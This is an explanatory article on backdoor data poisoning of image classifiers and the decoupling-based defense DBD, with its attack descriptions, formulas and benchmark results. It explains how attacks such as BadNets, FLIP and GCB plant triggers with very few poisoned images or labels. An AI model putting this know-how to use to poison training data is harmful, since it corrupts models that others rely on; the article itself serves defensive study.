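# Decoupling representation learning from labels to block backdoor implanting

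## Backdoor poisoning and learning without labels

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target label, whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Attackers can plant it by tampering with training data, since people who train large models rarely collect all of their data themselves. One family of defenses tries to keep the backdoor from forming by training most of the network on the images alone and using the labels late, and only in part. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents this approach as a three-stage method called decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD).

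### A poisoned dataset

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark dataset of 32×32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and cat. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues poisoned 2,500 of the training images by stamping the same 2×2-pixel square on each and changing its label to class 3, cat. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that was altered, was therefore 5%.

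They then trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on all 50,000 images in the usual way. The model classified 94.92% of the untouched test images correctly, which is normal for this network. When they stamped the square on test images from the other nine classes, the model classified 100% of them as cats. The training itself worked normally, but the model learned to rely on the square because it always comes with the label "cat" in the poisoned data and is much easier to detect than a cat.

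An attacker can succeed with far fewer images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reran the stamp-and-relabel attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 samples. Around 50 poisoned samples, few enough for one dishonest member of a data collection team to insert, gave a success rate above 90%.

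Two measures describe the outcome. Write $f(x)$ for the class the trained model assigns to image $x$, $y$ for the true class, $y_t$ for the target label and $G(x)$ for the image with the trigger added. Then, over the test set,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right]$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that belong to the target class, because classifying a stamped image of a cat as a cat is no evidence of a backdoor. Even a model with no backdoor will score above zero on the first measure. If it gets 5% of images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will classify about half a percent of the non-cat images as cats.

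Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A model that labels everything a dog has an attack success rate of zero when the target is cat. One rival defense that Huang and colleagues tested adds noise to every training update. It reduced the success rate of the attack above from 100% to 14.56%, but clean accuracy fell to 44.24%.

### What each side controls

The threat model is data poisoning. The attacker can change any image or label in the training set, but not the network design, the loss function or the training procedure. The defender controls all of the training but does not know which samples are poisoned. Huang and colleagues also assume the defender has no separate set of images known to be clean, which many other defenses require. Someone who trains a model on data from an outside supplier is in roughly the defender's position.

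Within those limits, an attacker can poison images, labels, or both. This choice affects which defense is suitable. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) matches dirty-label attacks with defenses that check labels against images, and clean-label attacks with defenses that inspect what the network has learned.

A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to images of other classes and changes their labels to the target label, as in the example of the frog with the square. The attack's weakness is that these labels are plainly wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. A person checking the worst 300 would have seen about 20 of the poisoned images.

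A clean-label attack alters only images of the target class and leaves their correct labels in place. Simply stamping a square on some images of the target class, such as cats, hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried this with each CIFAR-10 class as the target, only one of the ten classes passed 50% attack success, even with 25% of the target class stamped (2.5% of the whole set). The model can recognize a stamped cat from the cat, and can do so without learning much about the square. They therefore made the cat harder to recognize by slightly altering the image's pixels before stamping it. They chose the changes that most increased the error of a separately trained classifier, while keeping them small enough that a person would still accept the label. With this step, 75 images (1.5% of the target class, 0.15% of the whole set) gave more than 50% attack success for half of the classes.

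In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes only the labels, and the trigger first appears at test time. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) defines the attacker as someone who can falsify labels but cannot otherwise interfere with training. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels and reached an attack success rate of 99.4%, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.8%. Their method, FLIP, starts from an ordinary dirty-label attack. As *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) explains, the attacker first trains models privately on a stamped and relabeled copy of the data and records the path their training takes. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would send a new model along the same path, and rounds the result to a set of outright label changes.

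If the defender discards every label, nothing remains of a clean-image attack, because it never altered the images. A dirty-label attack leaves its stamped images in the data, but nothing links them to the target label. A clean-label attack loses the least, because its altered images all remain in the data and all actually belong to the target class.

### Attacks and datasets that recur

Six attacks appear again and again in tests of these defenses. The first four below are dirty-label attacks and the last two are clean-label.

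- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a sticker that made a street sign classifier read stop signs as speed limits.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image, for example nine parts photograph to one part Hello Kitty.
- WaNet adds nothing to the image and bends it slightly instead. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, fooled human inspectors on 28% of images, against less than 8% for each of four older attacks.
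- The input-aware attack (IAB), from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a generator network to produce a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- The label-consistent attack is the method of Turner and colleagues described above: make images of the target class hard to recognize, then stamp them.
- SIG lays faint sinusoidal stripes over images of the target class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tried it on traffic signs and altered 20% of the target class.

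Some of these attacks were first proposed under a different threat model. Gu and colleagues assumed that the customer outsources training, so the attacker could change the training settings or even set the network's parameters by hand. Nguyen and Tran also gave the attacker full control of training in both of their papers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defenses in one code base, still lists WaNet and the input-aware attack as needing that control.

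A defender who never trains the model cannot use a training-time defense, so researchers have to recast these attacks as data poisoning to test such a defense against them. BadNets is easy to recast, but WaNet took more work. Huang and colleagues kept WaNet's default settings on CIFAR-10, but those settings failed on larger ImageNet photographs. With the default 4×4 grid of control points for the warp, attack success was 6.87% even at doubled strength. It reached 96.22% only after they refined the grid to 224×224. A low success rate for a recast attack can therefore reflect a badly tuned attack as well as a good defense, so the attack's success rate on an undefended model is the first figure to check.

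Most of the tests use CIFAR-10. GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet are also common. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic sign photographs with 43 classes and about 39,000 training images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### Encoder, head and SimCLR

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all of the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, often a single layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary supervised training adjusts both parts at once to fit the labels, so a false label can affect the features as well as the prediction.

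Self-supervised pretraining trains the encoder without labels. DBD uses SimCLR for this, a method from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each. The encoder turns all $2N$ views into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features of view $i$ into a vector $z_i$. (The projection head is separate from the classifier's head, and the trainer discards it afterward.) For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

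$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way. The sum runs over all views in the batch except $i$, including $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the loss concentrate on the views most similar to $i$. Training minimizes the average of $\ell_{i,j}$ over all matching pairs, in both orders.

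Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 images, which give 1,024 views, so the network in effect has to pick out each view's partner from the 1,023 other views. The loss falls when partners get similar vectors and non-partners get dissimilar ones.

What the encoder learns depends on how the views differ. Much of what it learns comes from random cropping. One view may show a dog's head and the other its back, and the encoder has to give them similar features. But two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so with cropping alone, a network could match them by color without learning anything about shape. SimCLR therefore also shifts the colors of each view at random, which makes color an unreliable way to match them.

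This loss doesn't use class labels. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that after SimCLR training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, images stamped with the trigger lay close to others of their true class in feature space. They attribute this to the random alterations damaging the trigger. Other researchers have since designed triggers to survive this kind of training.

### Semi-supervised training with MixMatch

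An encoder alone does not classify anything, so the defender still needs some labels. Semi-supervised training uses labeled and unlabeled samples together, which suits a defender who trusts the labels of only part of the data. DBD uses *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which works in three steps.

MixMatch first makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of each unlabeled image, runs the current model on both copies and averages the predicted class probabilities. The result is a pseudo-label, which is a label that the model predicts for a sample and then trains on.

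Next, MixMatch sharpens the guess. If $p_i$ is the average probability of class $i$, the sharpened value is

$$\mathrm{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

with the sum over all classes. The temperature $T$ is 0.5 by default, which amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling. A guess of 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog becomes roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. This pushes the model toward confident predictions on images it has no labels for.

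Then comes the mixing. MixMatch pairs each sample with another drawn at random from the labeled and unlabeled samples together, and replaces it with a weighted average of the two:

$$x' = m\,x_1 + (1-m)\,x_2, \qquad p' = m\,p_1 + (1-m)\,p_2$$

where $x_1, x_2$ are the images, $p_1, p_2$ their given or guessed labels, and $m$ a random weight of at least one half, so that the mixture stays closer to the first sample. The model trains on these mixtures with the loss

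$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_X + \lambda_U \mathcal{L}_U$$

$\mathcal{L}_X$ is the usual cross-entropy on mixtures that began as labeled samples. $\mathcal{L}_U$ is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the guessed label on mixtures that began as unlabeled samples, and $\lambda_U$ sets its weight. Berthelot and colleagues chose the squared difference because it is bounded, which limits the harm from a badly wrong guess.

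An image classifier can perform well with few labels. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabeled, MixMatch reached an error rate of 6.24%, against 4.17% for the same network trained on all 50,000 labels. With only 250 labels, the error was 11.08%. These results suggest that a defender might lose little accuracy by discarding half of the labels, but Berthelot and colleagues drew their labeled images at random from a clean dataset. A defender with poisoned data has to choose which labels to keep, and may keep some of the attacker's.

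## Why dirty-label backdoors need the link between trigger and label

Huang and colleagues blame backdoors on ordinary supervised training. In their account, a large network has enough capacity to learn what the trigger looks like. Training on the labels then pulls the triggered images together in feature space and ties them to the target label. For dirty-label attacks, the case for learning features without labels rests on four premises:

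1. A backdoor is a learned association between the trigger and the target label.
2. In a dirty-label attack, only the false labels carry that association.
3. Features learned without labels therefore cannot contain it.
4. A classifier fitted on such features, with few false labels, will not recreate it.

Clean-label attacks break premise 2 because their triggered images all belong to the target class, so the trigger is associated with that class even without labels. Premise 3 may not hold when an attacker designs a trigger to survive self-supervised pretraining, or when the defender downloads an encoder that is already poisoned. Premise 4 fails if the defender trusts false labels, or if the model gives triggered images the target label as a pseudo-label after the defender has discarded the attacker's labels. Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it doesn't specify how the model learns the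 association. In a clean-image attack, the model learns it without any stamped images.

### What leaving out the labels guarantees

Premise 3 is easy to prove in a strict sense. Suppose two attackers stamp the same square on the same 2,500 photographs of frogs and trucks, but one labels them all "cat" and the other labels them all "ship". Self-supervised pretraining uses only the images, so with the same random seed it produces the same encoder from both datasets. That encoder cannot contain a link from the square to "cat", because it would be identical if the target label were "ship".

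The proof does not cover the square itself. The square appears in 2,500 of the encoder's training images, so the encoder may learn to register it, as it does fur or wheels. If it does, a head trained on the false labels can easily learn that the square means "cat". The defense therefore needs an encoder that barely registers the trigger or a head trained on very few false labels, and preferably both.

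The proof also does not apply to clean-label attacks, in which the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. An attacker targeting "cat" therefore stamps different images from one targeting "ship", so the encoders trained on them can differ too.

### The link measured in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. Let $S$ be 1 if an image carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$ is

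$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the mutual information between the trigger and a label $Z$ is

$$I(S;Z) = h(P(S{=}1)) - \sum_z P(Z{=}z)\,h(P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}z))$$

Take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a dirty-label attack on the class "cat". The attacker stamps 2,500 images, about 278 from each of the nine other classes, and relabels them. Now 5% of all images carry the trigger. The label "cat" covers 7,500 images, or 15% of the set, and a third of those are stamped. The other labels cover no stamped images, so they leave no uncertainty. With $Y$ for the given label,

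$$I(S;Y) = h(0.05) - 0.15\,h(1/3) = 0.2864 - 0.1377 \approx 0.149 \text{ bits}$$

Without the labels, an encoder has only the content of the pictures to go on. The true class $C$ can stand in for that content. None of the 5,000 true cats carries the trigger, and 2,500 of the other 45,000 images do, which is one in 18:

$$I(S;C) = h(0.05) - 0.9\,h(1/18) = 0.2864 - 0.2786 \approx 0.008 \text{ bits}$$

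About 95% of the link between trigger and label is gone. What remains works against the attacker, because in this dataset a stamp means that the picture is *not* a cat.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker might stamp 1,250 images, all of them true cats. That is a quarter of the target class and 2.5% of the whole set:

$$I(S;C) = h(0.025) - 0.1\,h(0.25) = 0.1687 - 0.0811 \approx 0.088 \text{ bits}$$

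Every label in this dataset is correct, so the trigger shares the same 0.088 bits of information with the given label as with the true class. Removing the labels does not reduce the information the trigger shares with the true class.

These figures describe what a network could learn from the data, but it may not learn it. When Turner and colleagues only stamped the trigger on this share of the target class, the attack mostly failed, even though the network was trained with labels.

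### Where the triggered images end up

Huang and colleagues looked for the link between trigger and label inside trained networks. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and, separately, with the label-consistent attack, then trained one ResNet-18 with labels and another with SimCLR on each poisoned set. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which places images with similar features near each other in two dimensions. The triggered images formed their own cluster in both supervised networks but lay close to images of their true class in both SimCLR networks.

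For BadNets, the four premises predict that a stamped frog stays among the frogs. This prediction is less reassuring for the label-consistent attack, where the true class is also the target class. If that class is cat, a stamped cat that stays among the cats is where the attacker wants it. Huang and colleagues explain this case separately. The attacker has altered these cats to make them hard to recognize, so to a network they resemble various other classes, and they scatter. Because this explanation depends on the alterations, it does not extend to a clean-label attack such as SIG, which only lays stripes over images of the target class.

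A t-SNE plot shows reasonably well which images are neighbors, but it is a poor guide to the distances between clusters or their relative sizes, and it can hide a trigger completely. The encoder's features have hundreds of dimensions. If one of them registers the square, a stamped frog's distance from other frogs hardly changes, yet a linear head can read that dimension directly. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, similarly caution that their plot made with UMAP, a related method, is qualitative and cannot establish that two groups of images have the same distribution.

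The settings used to make the DBD plots also affect how they look. The supervised panels show all of the triggered images, but the SimCLR panels show only 30% of them, which would make any cluster look sparser. Huang and colleagues also trained the SimCLR encoders in the plots for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), while the defense itself uses 100.

Their encoder-swap test is better evidence. When they replaced DBD's encoder with one trained with labels and left the rest of the method unchanged, the attack success rate was between 98.4% and 100% for all four attacks they tried. With the SimCLR encoder, the success rate was below 2%.

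They also tested the SimCLR encoder without the later stages of the defense. They froze it and trained only the head, on all 50,000 labels, including the false ones:

| Attack | Attack success, ordinary cross-entropy | Attack success, symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.20% | 5.12% |
| Blend | 12.19% | 6.24% |
| WaNet | 9.48% | 7.08% |
| Label-consistent | 5.87% | 5.43% |

The head mostly failed to learn the backdoor despite having every opportunity to, so these features encode the triggers only weakly. Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary error. Clean accuracy was only about 80% to 82%, and if the errors fell evenly on the wrong classes, about 2% of non-cats would be classified as cats even without a backdoor. Cats are also easy to confuse with other animals, which would raise that figure.

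Ordinary error does not explain all of Blend's attack success. Symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to be less sensitive to wrong labels, halved that success while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. This suggests that the head had learned part of the backdoor from the false labels. Premise 4 therefore needs its condition that few false labels remain.

### When the poison is only in the labels

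Clean-image attacks test premise 4 on its own. They leave the images untouched, so pretraining produces the same encoder as a clean dataset would, and a backdoor can enter only through the labels the defender uses afterward.

FLIP's false labels imitate the effect of a stamped dataset on training. Jha and colleagues compared the weight updates from clean images with altered labels to those from an ordinary stamped dataset. For roughly the first 200 batches, the altered labels produced updates much like those from clean data. The updates then turned abruptly toward those from the stamped data, moving the network toward a backdoored state even though no training image contained the trigger.

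How this works is only partly clear. FLIP does not seem to work simply by relabeling images that look like the trigger. When Jha and colleagues picked images by their pixel similarity to the trigger, the attack was about as weak as when they picked at random from the source class, and both methods needed around ten times as many false labels as FLIP. The choice of trigger matters too. With 1,500 false labels, faint stripes across the image reached 99.8% attack success, while a trigger of three altered pixels reached 29.9%. Jha and colleagues suspect an intrinsic relationship between certain images and the trigger.

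GCB, the attack that Xu and colleagues introduced, uses a generative network to find a trigger already in the dataset, one that varies naturally within the classes and is easy for a classifier to detect. In color photographs, the trigger was mostly color. The attacker relabels the images that show the trigger most strongly, and at test time the generator adds it to any photograph.

GCB is in effect a dirty-label attack with a natural trigger. Suppose 2,500 relabeled images came evenly from the nine other classes and were the only images with the feature. The feature would then have 0.149 bits of mutual information with the given label and 0.008 bits with the true class, the same as for the stamped square. Real features are less clear-cut, but GCB needs very few examples. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues relabeled 45 images, 0.1% of those outside the target class, and the attack succeeded 98.5%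 of the time.

The same group tested defenses against both attacks on CIFAR-10, at a 5% poisoning rate. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, report these results for DBD and for ASD, a later method that keeps updating its clean pool during training:

| Defense | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | GCB: attack success | GCB: clean accuracy |
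|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 89.9% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| DBD | 1.6% | 92.3% | 6.9% | 91.2% |
| ASD | 62.2% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 90.9% |

DBD's result against FLIP is close to what ordinary errors would produce. A model with 92.3% clean accuracy that spread its errors evenly would assign the target label to about 0.9% of images from other classes. GCB's 6.9% is well above that. Since the encoder is clean, the excess comes either from false labels that DBD kept or from the generator making the test images harder to classify. DBD also raised clean accuracy against both attacks, as expected from a method that discards many false labels.

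Both defenses trust some of the given labels, but they choose those labels with different models, which probably explains the gap. DBD first selects labels using a head on top of an encoder that was trained without labels. ASD starts without such an encoder and selects labels using a network already trained on the ones it accepted earlier. If some of those are false, the network fits them, and similar false labels then look correct. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

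GCB's false labels are also hard to spot. In the GCB paper, Xu and colleagues ran CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to find label errors. CleanLab gave many relabeled images confidence scores at least as high as those of correctly labeled ones. Five training methods designed for noisy labels also failed. Xu and colleagues argue that these methods failed because they are built for random mistakes, whereas GCB's mistakes follow a rule that a network can learn.

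Selection also has to be extremely accurate. If 45 well-chosen images are enough to plant the backdoor, a defender who removes 98% of 2,500 false labels could still fail. Monitoring the training images gives little warning, because the feature is weaker in them than in the test images. Attack success on test images approached 100% within four epochs, while the network was still slow to learn the false labels on the training images.

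*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives separate evidence that the features used for selection matter. The paper tested FLIP with 1,500 false labels intended to make a model classify dogs with the trigger as cats. It scored each training image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbors in feature space had a different label. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

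In the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels, the AUROC for detecting false labels was 0.546, barely better than chance. It was 0.967 in the features of DINOv2, a public encoder trained on web images without labels, and 0.995 when the first network's architecture was trained on the correct labels. A defender with correct labels would not need the test, but the last result shows that fitting the false labels, rather than supervised training itself, makes the features useless for finding them.

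Even with good features, some attacks still partly worked. A related check compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks mislabeled as deer. For dogs mislabeled as cats, cats as dogs and cars as trucks, it started between 94% and 99% and fell only to about 24%. A clean model already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so ordinary confusion explains only part of the remaining attack success.

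The encoder maps some dog images close to cat images. For 265 of the 5,000 dogs in the training set, at least half of the nearest neighbors were cats, so the label "cat" would not look out of place. No truck had deer as at least half of its nearest neighbors. An attacker who targets two similar classes can use such borderline images, and an encoder trained without labels gives the defender little reason to distrust their labels.

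## Decoupled training in three stages

DBD applies this argument in three stages. The defender first trains the encoder without labels, then trains a head on all the given labels to see which ones fit badly, and finally trains the whole network using only the labels that fit well. Huang and colleagues call this decoupling because ordinary training fits the encoder and the head together, while DBD fits them separately before training them together.

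Let $\theta_e$ be the encoder's parameters and $\theta_h$ the head's. Let $p(x; \theta_e, \theta_h)$ be the class probabilities the network assigns to image $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training set of images $x$ with their given labels $y$, some of which are false. Each stage solves one optimization problem.

### Stage 1: an encoder trained on images alone

$$\theta_e^* = \arg\min_{\theta_e} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_1(x;\theta_e)$$

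$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the SimCLR loss. The label $y$ appears under the sum, but the loss does not use it. Huang and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs, fewer than is usual for SimCLR. The encoder only has to group similar images well enough for the next stage, and stage 3 trains it further.

This stage is meant to keep triggered images close to other images of their true class. If they formed their own cluster, as they do after training on the false labels, the rest of the method would help the attacker. The head could easily fit the false labels, and their low loss would make them look like the most trustworthy labels in the dataset. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by Blend, and most of the poisoned samples ended up with a low loss.

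### Stage 2: a head that exposes false labels

$$\theta_h^* = \arg\min_{\theta_h} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_2\big(p(x;\theta_e^*,\theta_h),\, y\big)$$

The defender now freezes the encoder and trains the head for 10 epochs on every given label, including the false ones. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the head is a single layer with 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters.

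The head is trained on all the labels, including the false ones, because the defender doesn't yet know which are false. Its main purpose at this stage is to help find them. In the BadNets example, about 278 of the 5,000 frogs carry the square and the label "cat", while the other 4,722 have the correct label. If the encoder places all 5,000 close together, correct labels outnumber false ones by 17 to 1. A linear head gives similar predictions to images with similar features, so it will classify nearly all of them as frogs.

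Samples with false labels then have a high loss. If the head assigns a 5% probability to "cat" for a stamped frog labeled as a cat, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. For an ordinary frog that the head classifies correctly with 80% confidence, the loss is about 0.2. DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy as $\mathcal{L}_2$, which widens this gap between poisoned and clean samples.

The defender ranks all samples by this loss and puts the lowest 50% in the clean pool. The rest form the suspicious pool and lose their labels. On CIFAR-10, each pool has 25,000 images. With 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset, at least 22,500 correct labels are discarded. Huang and colleagues accept this because they want as few poisoned samples as possible in the clean pool and don't need to separate the two kinds exactly. They counted 8 poisoned samples in the clean pool for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38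 for WaNet.

Without stage 2, the defender would have to choose at random which labels to keep. A random half of the dataset would contain about 1,250 of the 2,500 false labels, and its poisoning rate would still be 5%.

### Stage 3: fine-tuning the whole network

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_h} \mathcal{L}_3\big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{susp}};\, \theta_e,\theta_h\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_3$ is the MixMatch loss, with the clean pool as labeled data and the suspicious pool's images as unlabeled data. Training starts from $\theta_e^*$ and $\theta_h^*$ and now adjusts both. Huang and colleagues ran this stage for 190 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet.

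They give two reasons for not stopping after stage 2. The frozen encoder has never adapted to the classes, so the classifier is less accurate than one trained normally. The stamped images also disturb the head's training, because the encoder places each among images of one class, but its label is for another.

Stage 3 addresses both problems. The encoder can adapt to the classes, and the network's own pseudo-label replaces the stamped frog's "cat" label. If the pseudo-label is "frog", training on the image as a frog with a square on it should teach the network to ignore the square. If the network already predicts "cat", the same step strengthens the backdoor.

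After every epoch of this stage, the defender ranks the samples again by their loss under the current network and makes the lowest-loss half the new clean pool. Correct labels on difficult images can therefore return to the pool as the network improves. But if the network begins to associate the trigger with the target label, the loss on the false labels will fall and more of them will enter the pool, where they strengthen the association.

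### Results on dirty-label attacks

Huang and colleagues tested DBD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a random 30-class subset of ImageNet with 38,939 training images and 1,500 test images. The poisoning rate was 5%, and the target label was class 3 on both datasets. They kept half of the labels in every case. The BadNets trigger was the 2×2 square on CIFAR-10 and a 32×32 Apple logo on ImageNet. Blend used the Hello Kitty picture on CIFAR-10 and random noise on ImageNet.

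| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23% | 80.99% | 90.49% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset | Blend | 82.07% | 81.63% | 95.57% | 0.16% |
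| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 80.98% | 82.05% | 96.22% | 0.33% |

The remaining attack success rate is about what would be expected from a model without a backdoor. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.41% clean accuracy that spread its errors evenly would assign the target label to 0.84% of images from other classes. Only Blend on CIFAR-10 is clearly higher, at about twice the expected rate.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points, slightly more than the drop of under 2% stated in the paper's text for dirty-label attacks. On the ImageNet subset, it rose for two attacks and fell for one. The subset has 1,500 test images, so a one-point change is only 15 images, and these results show no measurable loss or gain.

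The paper also compares DBD with defenses that need more from the defender. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model and retrains the model to ignore it. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images and uses it to repair the original. Huang and colleagues gave both methods a clean 5% of the training data and tuned NAD separately for each attack. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse preserved more clean accuracy than DBD and reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 2.33%, but it left WaNet's at 98.52%. NAD reduced the rates for BadNets and Blend to between 1% and 2%, and for WaNet to 9.49%. On the ImageNet subset, every attack succeeded more often against both methods than against DBD.

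With DBD, attack success stayed between 0.51% and 1.41% when the square was tested in five positions and at sizes from 1×1 to 4×4 pixels. A trigger that varied from image to image reached 0.4%. DBD also worked at a poisoning rate of 20%, which still leaves 40,000 correct labels in CIFAR-10, more than enough to fill a clean pool of 25,000. The three dirty-label attacks succeeded at most 0.17% of the time on photographs of 30 people from the face dataset VGGFace2, with a different network (DenseNet-121).

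The main setting a defender must choose is the share of labels to keep. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed fairly high even at 30% and that attack success was near zero at every share they tried, but they warn that a very large clean pool may contain enough poisoned samples to recreate the backdoor. The right share depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. If 20% of the samples have false labels, a defender who keeps 90% of the labels will keep at least half of the false ones.

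Differences of about a point between these results mean little. The public code repository, SCLBD's *DBD*, lists 0.31% attack success for Blend on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.73% in the paper. Later re-runs differ far more. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) measured a mean attack success of 2.24% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 but 99.82% for the input-aware attack, which Huang and colleagues had not tested. They also found that DBD took about 12 times as long as ordinary training.

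### What the ablation isolates

An ablation tests which parts of a method matter by removing or replacing them. Huang and colleagues compared full DBD with four reduced versions on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.92% / 100% | 94.14% / 98.25% | 94.29% / 98.64% |
| DBD with a supervised encoder | 93.66% / 100% | 93.47% / 99.93% | 81.91% / 98.40% |
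| Frozen SimCLR encoder, head trained with cross-entropy | 82.25% / 5.20% | 81.85% / 12.19% | 80.29% / 9.48% |
| Frozen SimCLR encoder, head trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34% / 5.12% | 82.30% / 6.24% | 81.15% / 7.08% |
| The same, with the head then tuned on the clean pool | 78.94% / 4.02% | 78.78% / 3.70% | 78.51% / 5.87% |
| Full DBD | 92.41% / 0.96% | 92.18% / 1.73% | 91.20% / 0.39% |

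DBD's failure with a supervised encoder shows that it needs pretraining without labels, but not why, because changing the encoder has two effects. Stage 3 starts from a network that already recognizes the trigger, and stage 2 probably fills the clean pool with false labels. Starting stage 3 from the supervised encoder, but with the clean pool chosen using the SimCLR encoder, could separate these effects, but none of the four versions does this.

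The frozen SimCLR encoder already prevents most of the backdoor, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 12 to 14 points. Few people would accept three times as many errors to avoid an attack that may not exist, so decoupling alone is not a practical defense at this level of pretraining.

Removing the suspicious labels and tuning only the head doesn't help much. Attack success falls by one to three points, but clean accuracy falls by another three or so. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of the suspicious samples. Selection bias probably adds to it. The clean pool consists of images that the head already classifies well, so further training on them does little to improve its accuracy on difficult ones.

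Moving from the tuned head to full DBD recovers about 13 points of clean accuracy and removes nearly all of the remaining attack success. Fewer ordinary errors explain only part of the drop in attack success. At the tuned head's 79% clean accuracy, if errors were spread evenly across classes, about 2.4% of images from other classes would be misclassified as the target. The tuned head's attack success rate was 1.3 to 3.5 points higher than that, while full DBD's was less than one point above its own expected rate for every attack.

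This step also changes two things at once, because the encoder becomes trainable and the suspicious images return as unlabeled data. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) provide some evidence on which change matters more. In their own defense, Harvey, they compared ordinary training on the clean pool with MixMatch on both pools. Clean accuracy differed by about one point at most, and neither method was consistently better. This suggests that most of DBD's recovery comes from training the encoder on labels. However, Harvey's clean pool had more than 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, so its unlabeled images had less to add than DBD's 25,000.

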